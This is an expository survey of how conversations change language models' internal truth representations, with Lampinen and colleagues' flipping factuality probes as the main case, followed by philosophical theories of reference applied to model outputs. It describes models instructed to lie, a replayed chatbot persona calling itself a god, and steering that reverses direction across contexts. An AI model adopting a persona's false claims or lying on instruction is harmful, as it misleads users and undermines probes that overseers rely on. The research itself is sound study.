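The researchers found that the model used several methods. One attention head did most of the copying of earlier answers. When the researchers inserted a false version of a fact, that head favoured the false answer too. The model also learned to recognise the identity element, which leaves everything it combines with unchanged, as zero does in addition. One part of the model raised the probability of both letters in the question, and another part lowered the probability of the identity.

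In one of the examples, the text contains these facts (leaving out repetitions):

pf = p, ee = n, ae = f, pp = e, pn = f

The model has to complete "pe =". The group contains p, e, f, a and n. In a group, combining p with two different elements can't give the same result, so the first, fourth and fifth facts rule out p, e and f. Combining two different elements with e can't give the same result either, so "ee = n" rules out n, which leaves a. The model scored 97% on problems of this type when the text contained 50 facts. It scored only about 60% on problems that required it to chain several facts together.

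Here the symbols clearly get their use from context alone, and the model applies that use to questions it has not seen answered. But Todd and colleagues trained their model specifically for this task, so its success doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text could do the same with "apple" or "Monday".

The facts also do not fully determine what the letters stand for. Suppose the example is about adding hours on a five-hour clock, numbered 0 to 4. All the facts are true if p, e, a, n and f stand for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, and also if they stand for 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0. The program that generated the text had assigned each letter to a particular hour, but the model could not work out which of these assignments the program had used, even from more facts of this kind. The model can still answer every question correctly, because the answers depend only on how the letters combine.

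## How a conversation changes what a language model represents as true

The experiments with graphs, symbols and letters gave a model new uses for single words, but a conversation can also change how a model represents whole claims. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates true answers from false ones, then measured how answers moved along it as a conversation went on.

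### Training a probe for factuality

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal representations. The kind used here gives a vector of activations h the score

φ = w · h + b

where w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that, as far as possible, vectors with the property score above zero and the rest score below it. Researchers call the direction in which w points the direction for that property.

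Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to help write yes/no questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and about the model itself, such as "Are you a large language model?" "Yes" was the factual answer to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a probe could not succeed just by telling the two words apart. The researchers gave Gemma each question once with "yes" and once with "no" and recorded the activations at the answer word, to see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained the probe on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

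The first probe was trained only on questions with no earlier text, and it separated true from false answers cleanly. The test questions then came after a short exchange about "opposite day", in which the user asks for the opposite of every real answer and two examples follow. In one, the model replies that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After this exchange, the false answers scored higher on the probe than the true ones. A probe for ethics flipped in the same way.

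This probe may have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give. That is normally the true answer, because developers train models to answer truthfully, but on opposite day it is the false one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set and still labelled each answer according to the facts. A probe that detected the expected answer would get half its training examples wrong. The new probe could still be detecting some other property that matches truth both normally and on opposite day, but this is a stricter test than most probes of this kind have to pass.

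### The margin score

To summarise the results, Lampinen and colleagues compared the scores of the two answers to each question:

margin = Σᵢ [ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the false answer. The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall and negative when the false answers do.

The table gives an invented example with two questions about chakras, which some Indian traditions describe as centres of energy in the body.

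| Question and factual answer | Yes / no scores before | Difference before | Yes / no scores after | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can doctors see chakras on an X-ray?" (no) | −2 / 2 | 4 | 3 / −1 | −4 |
| "Do medical textbooks leave out chakras?" (yes) | 1 / −2 | 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| Margin | | 7 | | −3 |

The margin becomes negative even though the factual answer to the second question still scores higher, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has flipped. The margin also stays the same when a conversation changes the scores of both answers equally, for example by lowering every score by 2.

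### Two replayed conversations

The researchers tested the second probe on two conversations. One was part of a published conversation with a chatbot about whether it was conscious. A different language model wrote the other, in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither, but the researchers put the text into its context as though it had, and then asked questions at different points.

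The margin for the general questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative in both cases. The answers that Gemma itself gave also changed, as their accuracy shows:

| Questions about | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
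| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the model could hardly have scored 0% without some way of telling the two answers apart. The conversation about chakras also affected the questions about identity, perhaps because the chatbot in it claims to be a god.

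The questions about consciousness are harder to score. One is "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the subjective qualities of experience, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it). Lampinen and colleagues counted "no" as the factual answer for a language model, though some philosophers would call the question open. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous. If "no" is the wrong answer about qualia, the scores still flipped, but not from true to false.

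Gemma had not written the original conversations, but the scores flipped in much the same way when it wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The researchers kept the user's messages as close to the original as they could. The probe detected factuality reliably from about a third of the way through the model's layers, and the flips appeared from there onwards.

### Arguments, corrections and stories

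The scores could also change back. In one scripted conversation, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin rose and fell depending on which side Gemma was playing.

In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its answers, and the model criticises what it has said. This moved the scores for the chakra questions much of the way back, but the margin did not become positive again. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

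Stories changed the scores far less than the conversation about consciousness did. The scores barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved more after a story about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more when the text presents it as having taken part than when the text is plainly fiction. Two stories are not enough to establish this, and the stories may also have contained less about the topics of the questions.

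### Other models and steering

The researchers repeated the two main tests on smaller versions of Gemma 3. The model with 12 billion weights showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the one with 4 billion showed little change. A larger model may be more easily influenced by a conversation, or the smallest one may be worse at following it. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B gave similar results on opposite day. It answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so the researchers could not reliably measure a flip on those questions.

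Because these probes read the activations at an answer the researchers had supplied, they can't show what causes the model to choose an answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on the activations just before the answer. They found a direction that predicted "yes" and steered the model by adding a vector in that direction. With no earlier text, steering made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say "no" to the questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely. An intervention that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

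The researchers acknowledge that they tested few concepts and few conversations, since each conversation needed its own questions, and that asking a question may itself affect the role the model is playing. They also note that the steering experiment does not show that the activations in the main tests affect the model's answers, because it changed activations at a different point in the text. They do not know what happens inside the model to change its representations.

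### The word and the probe

Suppose the probe at first scores "no" higher than "yes" for "Do you experience qualia?" and later scores "yes" higher. This might happen because the meaning of "qualia" has changed. If the model had come to use the word for any internal state that affects a program's output, "yes" would be true in that sense. The probe would still be tracking truth, and the experimenters would be wrong to count the answer as false.

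The same scores might instead come from a probe whose direction no longer tracks truth. "Qualia" could then mean what it always has, and the high score for "yes" would not be evidence that the model represents that answer as true. A flip in the scores does not establish either that the word's meaning has changed in the model's usage or that the researchers' probe has stopped tracking truth.

We can learn little about the word "qualia" from the experiments, because the probe reads activations at "yes" and "no" instead. The scores can also flip without any ordinary word changing its meaning, as they do in opposite day. The game requires a false answer to "Is the Earth larger than the sun?", and "yes" is false only if "Earth" and "sun" still refer to the Earth and the sun.

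*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a direction can stop representing truth. The researchers gave models true statements and false ones, such as "Beijing is a city in Serbia", with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed a factuality direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers where they first became clear, but diverged until they were almost opposite in the later layers.

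A classifier trained separately under each instruction could still distinguish true statements from false ones, so the model had not lost the information. But in the later layers, a probe trained only on honest answers would have labelled true statements false and false ones true when the model was told to lie. When Yang and colleagues copied activations from the lying condition into a few attention heads in the honest condition, both the answers and the direction separating true from false statements changed. They conclude that the two changes have a common cause, but do not claim that the change in direction produces the lies.

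A complete reversal like this does not fit the replayed conversations, where the scores for general facts hardly changed. The direction still separated true from false answers to questions about sound and space at the point where it misclassified the answers about chakras. If it no longer stood for truth, it must have stood for something that agrees with truth on general facts and with the chatbot on chakras, perhaps what the character in the conversation would accept as correct.

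Philosophers and computer scientists had already raised this worry about probes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) summarise the objection that a probe might detect how widely people believe a claim, or what somebody in the text believes, because these often go together with truth. They also tested how placing one statement before another changed the second statement's score. "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the score of "The children are wet", and related statements did generally affect the scores. But unrelated statements and even strings of random characters also affected the scores, when they should have made no difference. Some changes in any probe's score may therefore be unrelated to the earlier text's meaning. This is unlikely to explain the flips in Gemma, because the same conversations barely changed the scores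 on the general questions.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue more broadly against treating representations as fixed. They found that a model's activations vary along more independent dimensions as a text goes on, and that up to 80% of the variation in the activations at one token could be predicted from those at the 500 tokens before it. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into separate features, rely on the assumption that the features at each position are independent of those at earlier positions. The measurements show that this assumption is wrong. Lubana and colleagues propose a tool that first separates the part of the activations that the earlier text predicts from the part that is new. Their measurements don't show that any particular direction changes what it stands for, since a direction could keep its meaning while the activations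 around it changed a great deal.

### Playing a role or updating a belief

If the direction did keep its significance, and "qualia" and "chakra" their meanings, then the model came to represent false claims as true. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe this as playing a role rather than changing a belief. On this reading, the conversation indicates what kind of speaker the model's next words should come from, and the model's representations adjust to suit that speaker. This fits the argument between the two copies well, since an actor could read both parts, while a person who sincerely believed each side in turn would be very unusual. It also explains why a script written by another model worked as well as a conversation in which Gemma took part.

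The main alternative is that the model treats the text as evidence and updates its beliefs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give this idea a precise form. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a chatbot answering questions as a certain character would, such as a psychopath or a person who thinks life has no meaning. They then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. Their formula for the model's belief in the character c, based on Bayes' rule, is

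log [ P(c) / (1 − P(c)) ] = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where b reflects how likely the character seemed before any examples, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of any steering towards the character. The researchers fitted the constants a, b, γ and α to the model's answers.

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The probability of the character is then about 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. A belief can therefore seem to change suddenly even though the evidence for it has built up steadily. Steering that adds 2 to the right-hand side would reduce the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 36 to 16. On data not used to fit the constants, the formula's predictions correlated closely with the model's average behaviour (r = 0.98).

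Bigelow and colleagues use "belief" to mean a belief about which character is speaking, not a belief that the character's opinions are true. This is close to what Lampinen and colleagues mean by a role, and a model could identify its role by weighing evidence in this way. The formula fits the steering result from the chakras conversation less well. It implies that steering always pushes in the same direction, however much text has come before, but in that conversation the push was reversed. However, the two groups steered towards different properties, so this is not a direct counterexample.

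The belief-updating reading also covers cases where a model keeps changing its estimate of something. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. Its happiness ratings fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose when he rescued some frightened creatures. Simple probes could predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story. The story's events are enough to explain why the ratings changed, so the results don't suggest that "happy" changed its meaning.

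In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "belief" to mean the answers a model gives and the actions it chooses. They asked models to pick a side on a question, had them debate or read about it, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4's shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long political texts. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of a text may matter more than the facts in it.

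Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, and they note that a model's answers may not match whatever it believes internally. Their results show that conversation changes what models say on a much wider range of topics than consciousness and chakras, but the answers would change in the same way if the models were only playing a role.

Playing a role does not always flip a probe's scores. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. With a detailed prompt, the model always identified itself as the character. Yet the probe still classified false claims that the character would have believed as false, scoring them only slightly higher than false claims he would have rejected. Gemma's scores may have flipped because the replayed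 conversations had the chatbot itself making claims about the topic of the questions, whereas the prompts in this study described a character or gave facts about his life.

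## What theories of reference say about a language model's words

Before we can say whether a word has changed its referent in a language model's replies, we need to know whether it has a referent there at all. Philosophers disagree about this, and their reasons lead to different views about what a single conversation can change. We can compare the accounts by applying them to three cases:

- A user announces that a company's new product is called "strawberry", and the model uses the word in its replies.
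- In the graph-tracing experiment, words such as "apple" label the squares of a grid, and a model's activations for them come to match the layout.
- After a long conversation about consciousness, a model says that it experiences qualia, which it would have denied before.

### Whether text is enough

The usual argument that a language model's words don't refer is that a model trained only on text has nothing to connect its words to the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière,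 2023) retells the story with an octopus that may answer so well that nobody ever notices. Even so, the octopus knows nothing of coconuts except the signals, and it seems wrong to say that its signal for "coconut" refers to them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of those who disagreed might still accept that a model's words refer, since understanding may require more than reference.

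### Inherited reference

Suppose some ants at a picnic happen to walk in a pattern that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a language model is more like the ants or more like Luke.

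Luke can refer to Peano even though his only information about Peano comes from one false sentence he read. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Suppose developers train a model on the sentence Luke read, and the model produces it. The octopus argument treats the model's input as bare shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the input consists of words whose histories can fix what they refer to, even if the model has no access to those histories. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Steffen Koch, who defended conceptual engineering against Deutsch, gives a Kripkean argument that language models' words can refer.

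Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, but he gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that he can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things in the outside world without seeing or touching them, but weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy has a human mind and wants to get out.

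The argument depends on whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled. Membership may require the ability to draw ordinary inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They see no special difficulty for models in this, because a model learns connections between words best. Membership may also require intending to use words as the community does. Requiring explicit thoughts about reference would be too strict, since children refer to things without having any. But even a child seems to implicitly intend to use words as other people do, and it is unclear whether a language model has any such intention.

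Gary Ostertag denies that models refer or that their outputs are meaningful. The title of one of his articles, *Meaning by Courtesy*, suggests how he would explain our impression that the outputs are meaningful. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy give a different kind of reply, which they call an internalist rejoinder. Internalists look for the source of meaning in the speaker's mind. An internalist could accept that a name's history connects it to a person and still deny that histories explain what most words mean.

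If reference is inherited, the user who announces "strawberry" plays the same role for the model as the article did for Luke. The model can get the name from the user and refer to the product, even if it wrongly supposes that the product is a phone. But the model also learned the word from its training data, where it refers to a fruit. Kripke would say that the owner of the aardvark "Napoleon" refers to his pet because he intends to. If we are unsure whether a model has intentions, we need some other way to decide whether its word takes its reference from the user or from the training data.

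This account gives an odd result for the grid. If the researchers' assignment of words to squares counts as a baptism, "apple" refers to a square from the start of the list, before the model's activations show any trace of the grid. If it doesn't count, no later change in the activations can make "apple" refer to a square. "Qualia" is more straightforward. A model that wrongly claims to have qualia would still be talking about qualia, just as Luke was still talking about Peano when he made a mistake about him.

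### Derivative reference and new names

If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to copy it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative reference, because it depends on the biographer's use of the name. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. They use the theory to develop the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having thoughts of their own.

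Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald compare them with a simple program that picks words at random from a pile of human writing. They think each word the program copies still refers, but that a sensible sentence would be an accident and would not mean anything as a whole. They attribute the difference between this program and a large language model to causal sensitivity. The model writes intelligible sentences because its training data was intelligible, and it would have written gibberish if trained on gibberish. Grammar alone would not be enough, because a sentence such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense.

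Names that a model invents are a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model had no earlier use of the name to copy. They also imagine a model that draws a picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, so that even the things named would be new. They expect models to manage this but did not test it.

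A defender of derivative reference could look for human intentions elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions | Their objection |
|---|---|
| The people who rated the model's answers in training | Models without this training could probably invent names too |
| The model's creators | The same model could have been built only to measure how probable sentences are |
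| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process might produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | A reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has written in the sand |

The objection about the random prompt is not conclusive. It assumes that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if nobody had asked for a name, and we may think so only because we can solve the puzzle ourselves. The text also doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly, since it credits Starlight with a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate, and the best-known one was by the Abbé Sieyès. The name may refer to whoever fits the text best, as a descriptivist would expect. But if it refers to Robespierre because the model chose him, the model needs something like an intention.

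Lederman and Mahowald's own suggestion relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The simplest explanation of the "Marion Starlight" text is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. For anyone who finds interpretationism plausible, this is some evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald admit that one could instead deny that the invented name refers to anyone.

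They consider the appeal to readers the most promising of the four. It comes from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), where a word can be meaningful because of how its readers would understand it. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever are externalists but think that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings to apply to machines. Their view easily explains what "strawberry" refers to, since the user will take the model to be talking about the product. It gives no single answer for the grid, because someone who knows about the experiment would read "apple" as a label, while anyone else would see a list of ordinary words. Readers would presumably take "qualia" in its ordinary sense.

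The strawberry case is also easier to explain by derivative reference than "Marion Starlight" is, because a person introduces the name. Lederman and Mahowald count the user's prompt as part of the human text that a model draws on, so the model's "strawberry" can be a copy of the user's. Likewise, "apple" on the grid can refer only to whatever the researchers used it for. "Qualia" keeps the reference it had in human writing. If the model is only a technology, "I experience qualia" is meaningful but nobody has asserted it, much as a library doesn't assert what is in its books.

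### Functions acquired in training

A state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke can't misrepresent fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore set two conditions on reference. A state inside the system must carry information about a thing in the world, perhaps indirectly, and it must have the function of doing so because of how evolution, learning or training selected it. A frog's nervous system evolved to catch flies, so when the frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, it misrepresents the dirt as a fly.

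Few of us have been in contact with enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we learned about it from other people. A model also gets its information about uranium from human writing, so the first condition may be easier to meet than the octopus story suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can meet the second condition through fine-tuning, the further training it receives after learning to predict text. People rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and the training makes highly ranked answers more likely. Whether an answer is true depends on the world and not just on which words usually go together. The model therefore acquires the function of producing true answers, which it can fail to fulfil.

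Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is a relatively minor step. Models could already write impressive text before it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between words that refer and words that don't. This objection gives too much weight to how impressive the text is. On a theory of functions, whether a model's words refer depends on the model's history, though its abilities may be what made us ask. Prey animals' alarm, for example, has the function of detecting predators even though they often react to predators that aren't there. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out, in a post about the version of their paper published in 2026, that fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that the problem concerns how representations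 connect to things in the world, but considers it unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, in the 2023 version of their paper, that a model can acquire a function within one context. Suppose a user gives a model several colour words paired with numerical colour codes, then asks for the code of another colour. Whether the answer is right depends on the colour. They count this as learning, though what the model learns doesn't outlast the context. A representation could then refer to something for the length of a conversation.

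This claim is hard to reconcile with the stricter condition in their post, which requires that a state was selected because the information it carries helped the system persist or reproduce. A state that first appears in the middle of a conversation has no such history. Ruth Millikan's theory of functions offers a way to reconcile the two. Her example is a chameleon whose skin matches the surface it is sitting on. The exact pattern may be one that no earlier chameleon had, but it has a function because the mechanism that produced it evolved to match surfaces. Similarly, training might select a general ability to follow new definitions, which could give the word "strawberry" a function that no training text had given it.

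On the function view, whether a model represents the grid depends on how it makes its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models trained on the moves of a board game, which come to represent the position on the board because this helps them predict the next legal move. If a map of the grid helps a model predict the next word, the map might represent the grid for the same reason. If the map is only a side effect of induction circuits, it has no such function, however closely it matches the layout. This is the only one of these accounts on which the dispute about those circuits affects what the model represents.

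It also makes the third case simple to describe. If training gave some state the function of indicating which answers about the model are true, and the conversation causes that state to favour a false one, the model misrepresents itself, because the state keeps its meaning even when it fails to perform its function. A defender would need a different description if the conversation had given the state a new function, such as keeping the model in character.

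### Models as consumers of names

Grindrod thinks that because language models process words, we should start by asking what it takes to use a word that already has a meaning, rather than with theories of how minds represent things. He borrows a distinction from Gareth Evans's later work between the producers and the consumers of a naming practice. Producers know the named thing directly and can add new information about it, while consumers rely on information that others have passed on. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and we can still use it to refer to him. On Grindrod's account, language models are consumers of every name they use.

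Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod tries to do without this condition, but then needs another way to decide which practice a use of a word belongs to when the word has more than one. He suggests Michaelson's Futurism, on which later events can settle what a word referred to. If the model replies that strawberry is selling well, and the user goes on to discuss the product's sales, the model's word referred to the product. If the user instead says, "No, I meant our phone," the model was probably talking about fruit. This works well when somebody continues the conversation, but much of the text that language models produce gets no reply.

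Grindrod's other suggestion draws on Millikan's account of language, on which a word survives because using it benefits both speakers and listeners, and gets its meaning from this history. The history helps explain why a language model produces a word, since the model learned from a record of people using it, but plays no part in explaining why an ant traces a word in the sand. The same history would keep "qualia" tied to its ordinary use. The list of words from the grid gives "apple" no new use between speakers and listeners, unless we count the researchers.

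The model's claim to have qualia also contains the word "I", whose reference depends on context. Grindrod leaves such words for later work. Kaplan's rule is that "I" refers to the speaker, but if a model is playing a character, the speaker could be the model or the character. The reference of "I" might therefore change during a conversation while the reference of "qualia" stays the same.

### Conceptual role

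We have words for justice, prime numbers and quarks, though we have never perceived any of them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, conclude that meaning does not always need a link to perception. They defend conceptual role semantics, on which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text contains much information about those relations. They cite evidence that the distances between a network's representations of words match people's judgements of how similar the words are in meaning.

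In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires more than similar distances. A person who understands a word can also draw inferences with it and combine it with other words, and the distances do not show that a model can do either.

The account is most plausible for logical words. Someone who infers "It is cold" from "It is cold and wet", and "It is cold and wet" from the two separate statements, seems to understand "and" fully. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations between words may be enough for these words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even a model's "and" has no meaning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the opposite view, as its title indicates.

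Conceptual role has trouble fixing the reference of words like "coconut", mainly because many different sets of things can stand in the same relations. The letters in the clock example from *In-Context Algebra*, for instance, fitted two assignments of hours equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that something outside the network of concepts must pick out the right assignment. A defender of conceptual role can reply that this objection concerns reference, which is only one part of meaning. But then we can't use the account alone to determine whether a word's referent has changed.

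### Which changes of role are changes of meaning

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised another problem in *Holism* (1992). If a word's meaning depends on every inference a speaker makes with it, then any new belief changes that meaning. A pupil who learned that Vikings reached America before Columbus would no longer mean the same thing by "Columbus". She could not even have disagreed with her teacher about him beforehand, because they would have meant different things by the name.

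Let I be the set of inferences that a speaker makes with a word at one time, and J the set at a later time. A defender of conceptual role could say that the meaning has stayed the same under any of these conditions:

I = J (every inference counts)

I ∩ K = J ∩ K (only the inferences in a special set K count)

|I ∩ J| / |I ∪ J| ≥ t (enough of the inferences are the same)

The condition I = J leads directly to the problem about Columbus. A special set K lets us say that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" belongs to the word's meaning and the inference to "untidy" does not. But Quine argued that there is no principled way to separate inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that reflect our beliefs about the world. Fodor and Lepore thought defenders of conceptual role had never answered him.

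Counting shared inferences doesn't require a special set, but it has strange results in a long conversation. Suppose a word starts with ten inferences and each turn replaces one of the original ten with a new one. The sets before and after any single turn share 9 inferences out of 11, a score of 0.82, so if t is 0.8, no single turn changes the word's meaning. But compared with the original set, the score is 8 out of 12, or 0.67, after two turns and zero after ten, so the meaning has changed over the conversation. Fodor and Lepore also objected that we can count shared inferences only if we already know that the other words in them have kept their meanings.

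A defender could accept that meaning changes by degrees and that some cases have no clear answer. "Strawberry" would still be a clear case. Soon after the announcement, the model may stop inferring that a strawberry is edible and start inferring that it has a price and a manufacturer. So many important inferences would change at once that we would call it a new meaning by almost any standard.

The grid is a much poorer example of a change in conceptual role, although the theory of conceptual roles inspired the experiment. The model learns that "sand" may follow "apple" in a list, which is hardly an inference about apples or anything else. Lepori and colleagues found that models usually failed to use the layout for anything except continuing such a list. We would not normally say someone had learned a new meaning for a word if she could only recite it in the right order.

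Under conceptual role semantics, whether the model has changed the meaning of "qualia" depends on which inferences determine the word's meaning. If all of them do, the model's new claim to have qualia changes the meaning immediately. If only a special set does, the meaning may stay the same as long as the model still treats qualia as subjective qualities of experience, but it may change if the model begins to infer that every program with an internal state has qualia. Without a way to choose the special set, we can't use the theory to tell whether the model has changed what it means by "qualia" or only what it claims about itself.

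### The three cases compared

The table shows what each account implies about the words in the model's own text. Where an account does not directly address a case, the entry is based on that account's general principle.

| Account | "Strawberry" | "Apple" on the grid | "Qualia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reference | The product, if the model's use comes from the user's | A square, if the researchers' labels count as a baptism | No change |
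| Readers' understanding | The product | Depends on what the reader knows | No change |
| Derivative reference | The product, copied from the user | Whatever the researchers used it for | No change |
| Functions | The product, if a function can arise within a context | A square, if the map helps prediction | No change, unless the state gains a new function |
| Conceptual role | A new meaning | Little or no change | Depends on which inferences count |
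| No reference without intentions | No referent | No referent | No referent |

Even in the last row, the user can change what "strawberry" refers to in her own messages. She can also treat the model's reply as if it were about her product, and the reply may be just as useful to her.

### Whether a change inside the model matters

On the causal accounts, an announcement might be able to change a word's referent regardless of what happens inside the model. If so, a change in the model's activations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of reference.

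Suppose two people send a model the same message: "Our new product is called Strawberry. Write a slogan for it." One works for a phone company and the other for a drinks company. The model has the same weights and receives the same text, so it computes the same activations for both messages, and it may write the same slogan. On a causal account, "Strawberry" refers to a phone in one reply and a drink in the other, so the activations do not determine which product the word refers to. This resembles the Twin Earth thought experiment, except that anyone could carry it out.

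A word can also have a new referent before anything in the model reflects it. If a user writes "Strawberry sold out in a day" and only afterwards explains that Strawberry is a phone, the explanation can't alter the activations already computed at the first "Strawberry", because the model processes text from left to right. Those activations would be the same if she had gone on to talk about fruit, even though her word referred to the phone from the start. Conversely, the activations at "Peano" will differ between an obituary of Peano and a joke about him, although the referent is the same.

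These examples support the argument for the user's words, but the model's words are different. Suppose the model ignores the announcement and writes that strawberries are rich in vitamin C. It seems to be talking about fruit, although the user isn't. One history connects the model's word to the announcement and another connects it to the training data, so we still need a way to choose between them.

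Lederman and Mahowald's idea of causal sensitivity suggests a test that doesn't rely on intentions, which is to ask whether the model would have written something different if the user had not made the announcement. If the model would have written the same sentence about vitamin C anyway, its use of the word does not come from the announcement in the relevant way, but if it writes that Strawberry has a good camera and would not have done so otherwise, its use of the word does. The announcement can make this difference only by affecting what the model computes, so some internal difference is necessary for the model's own word to take on the new referent. That difference need not be large, occur at the word itself, or show up in a plot of the activations.

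Some settings don't require even this much. When a Python program swaps "print" and "len", the system that runs the code applies the swap to any lines a model adds, even if the model uses the names as if they hadn't been swapped. Ordinary conversation has no such system, so we have to look at how the model uses the word.

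## What evidence would separate a change of meaning from a change of belief or role

A speaker who answers "yes" to a question she used to answer "no" may have changed her mind, or she may have started using one of the words differently. In an example Davidson gave in 1974, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ mainly in where the rear mast stands. From the remark alone, you can't tell whether he misjudged the position of the mast or uses "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely.

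### Why answers alone do not settle the matter

Quine had raised a more general problem in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She will probably translate the word as "rabbit", but the speakers might be talking about attached rabbit parts, which are present whenever a rabbit is. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But first she must decide which of their words means "same", and a different translation of that word could make the answers fit "rabbit parts". Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers say and do.

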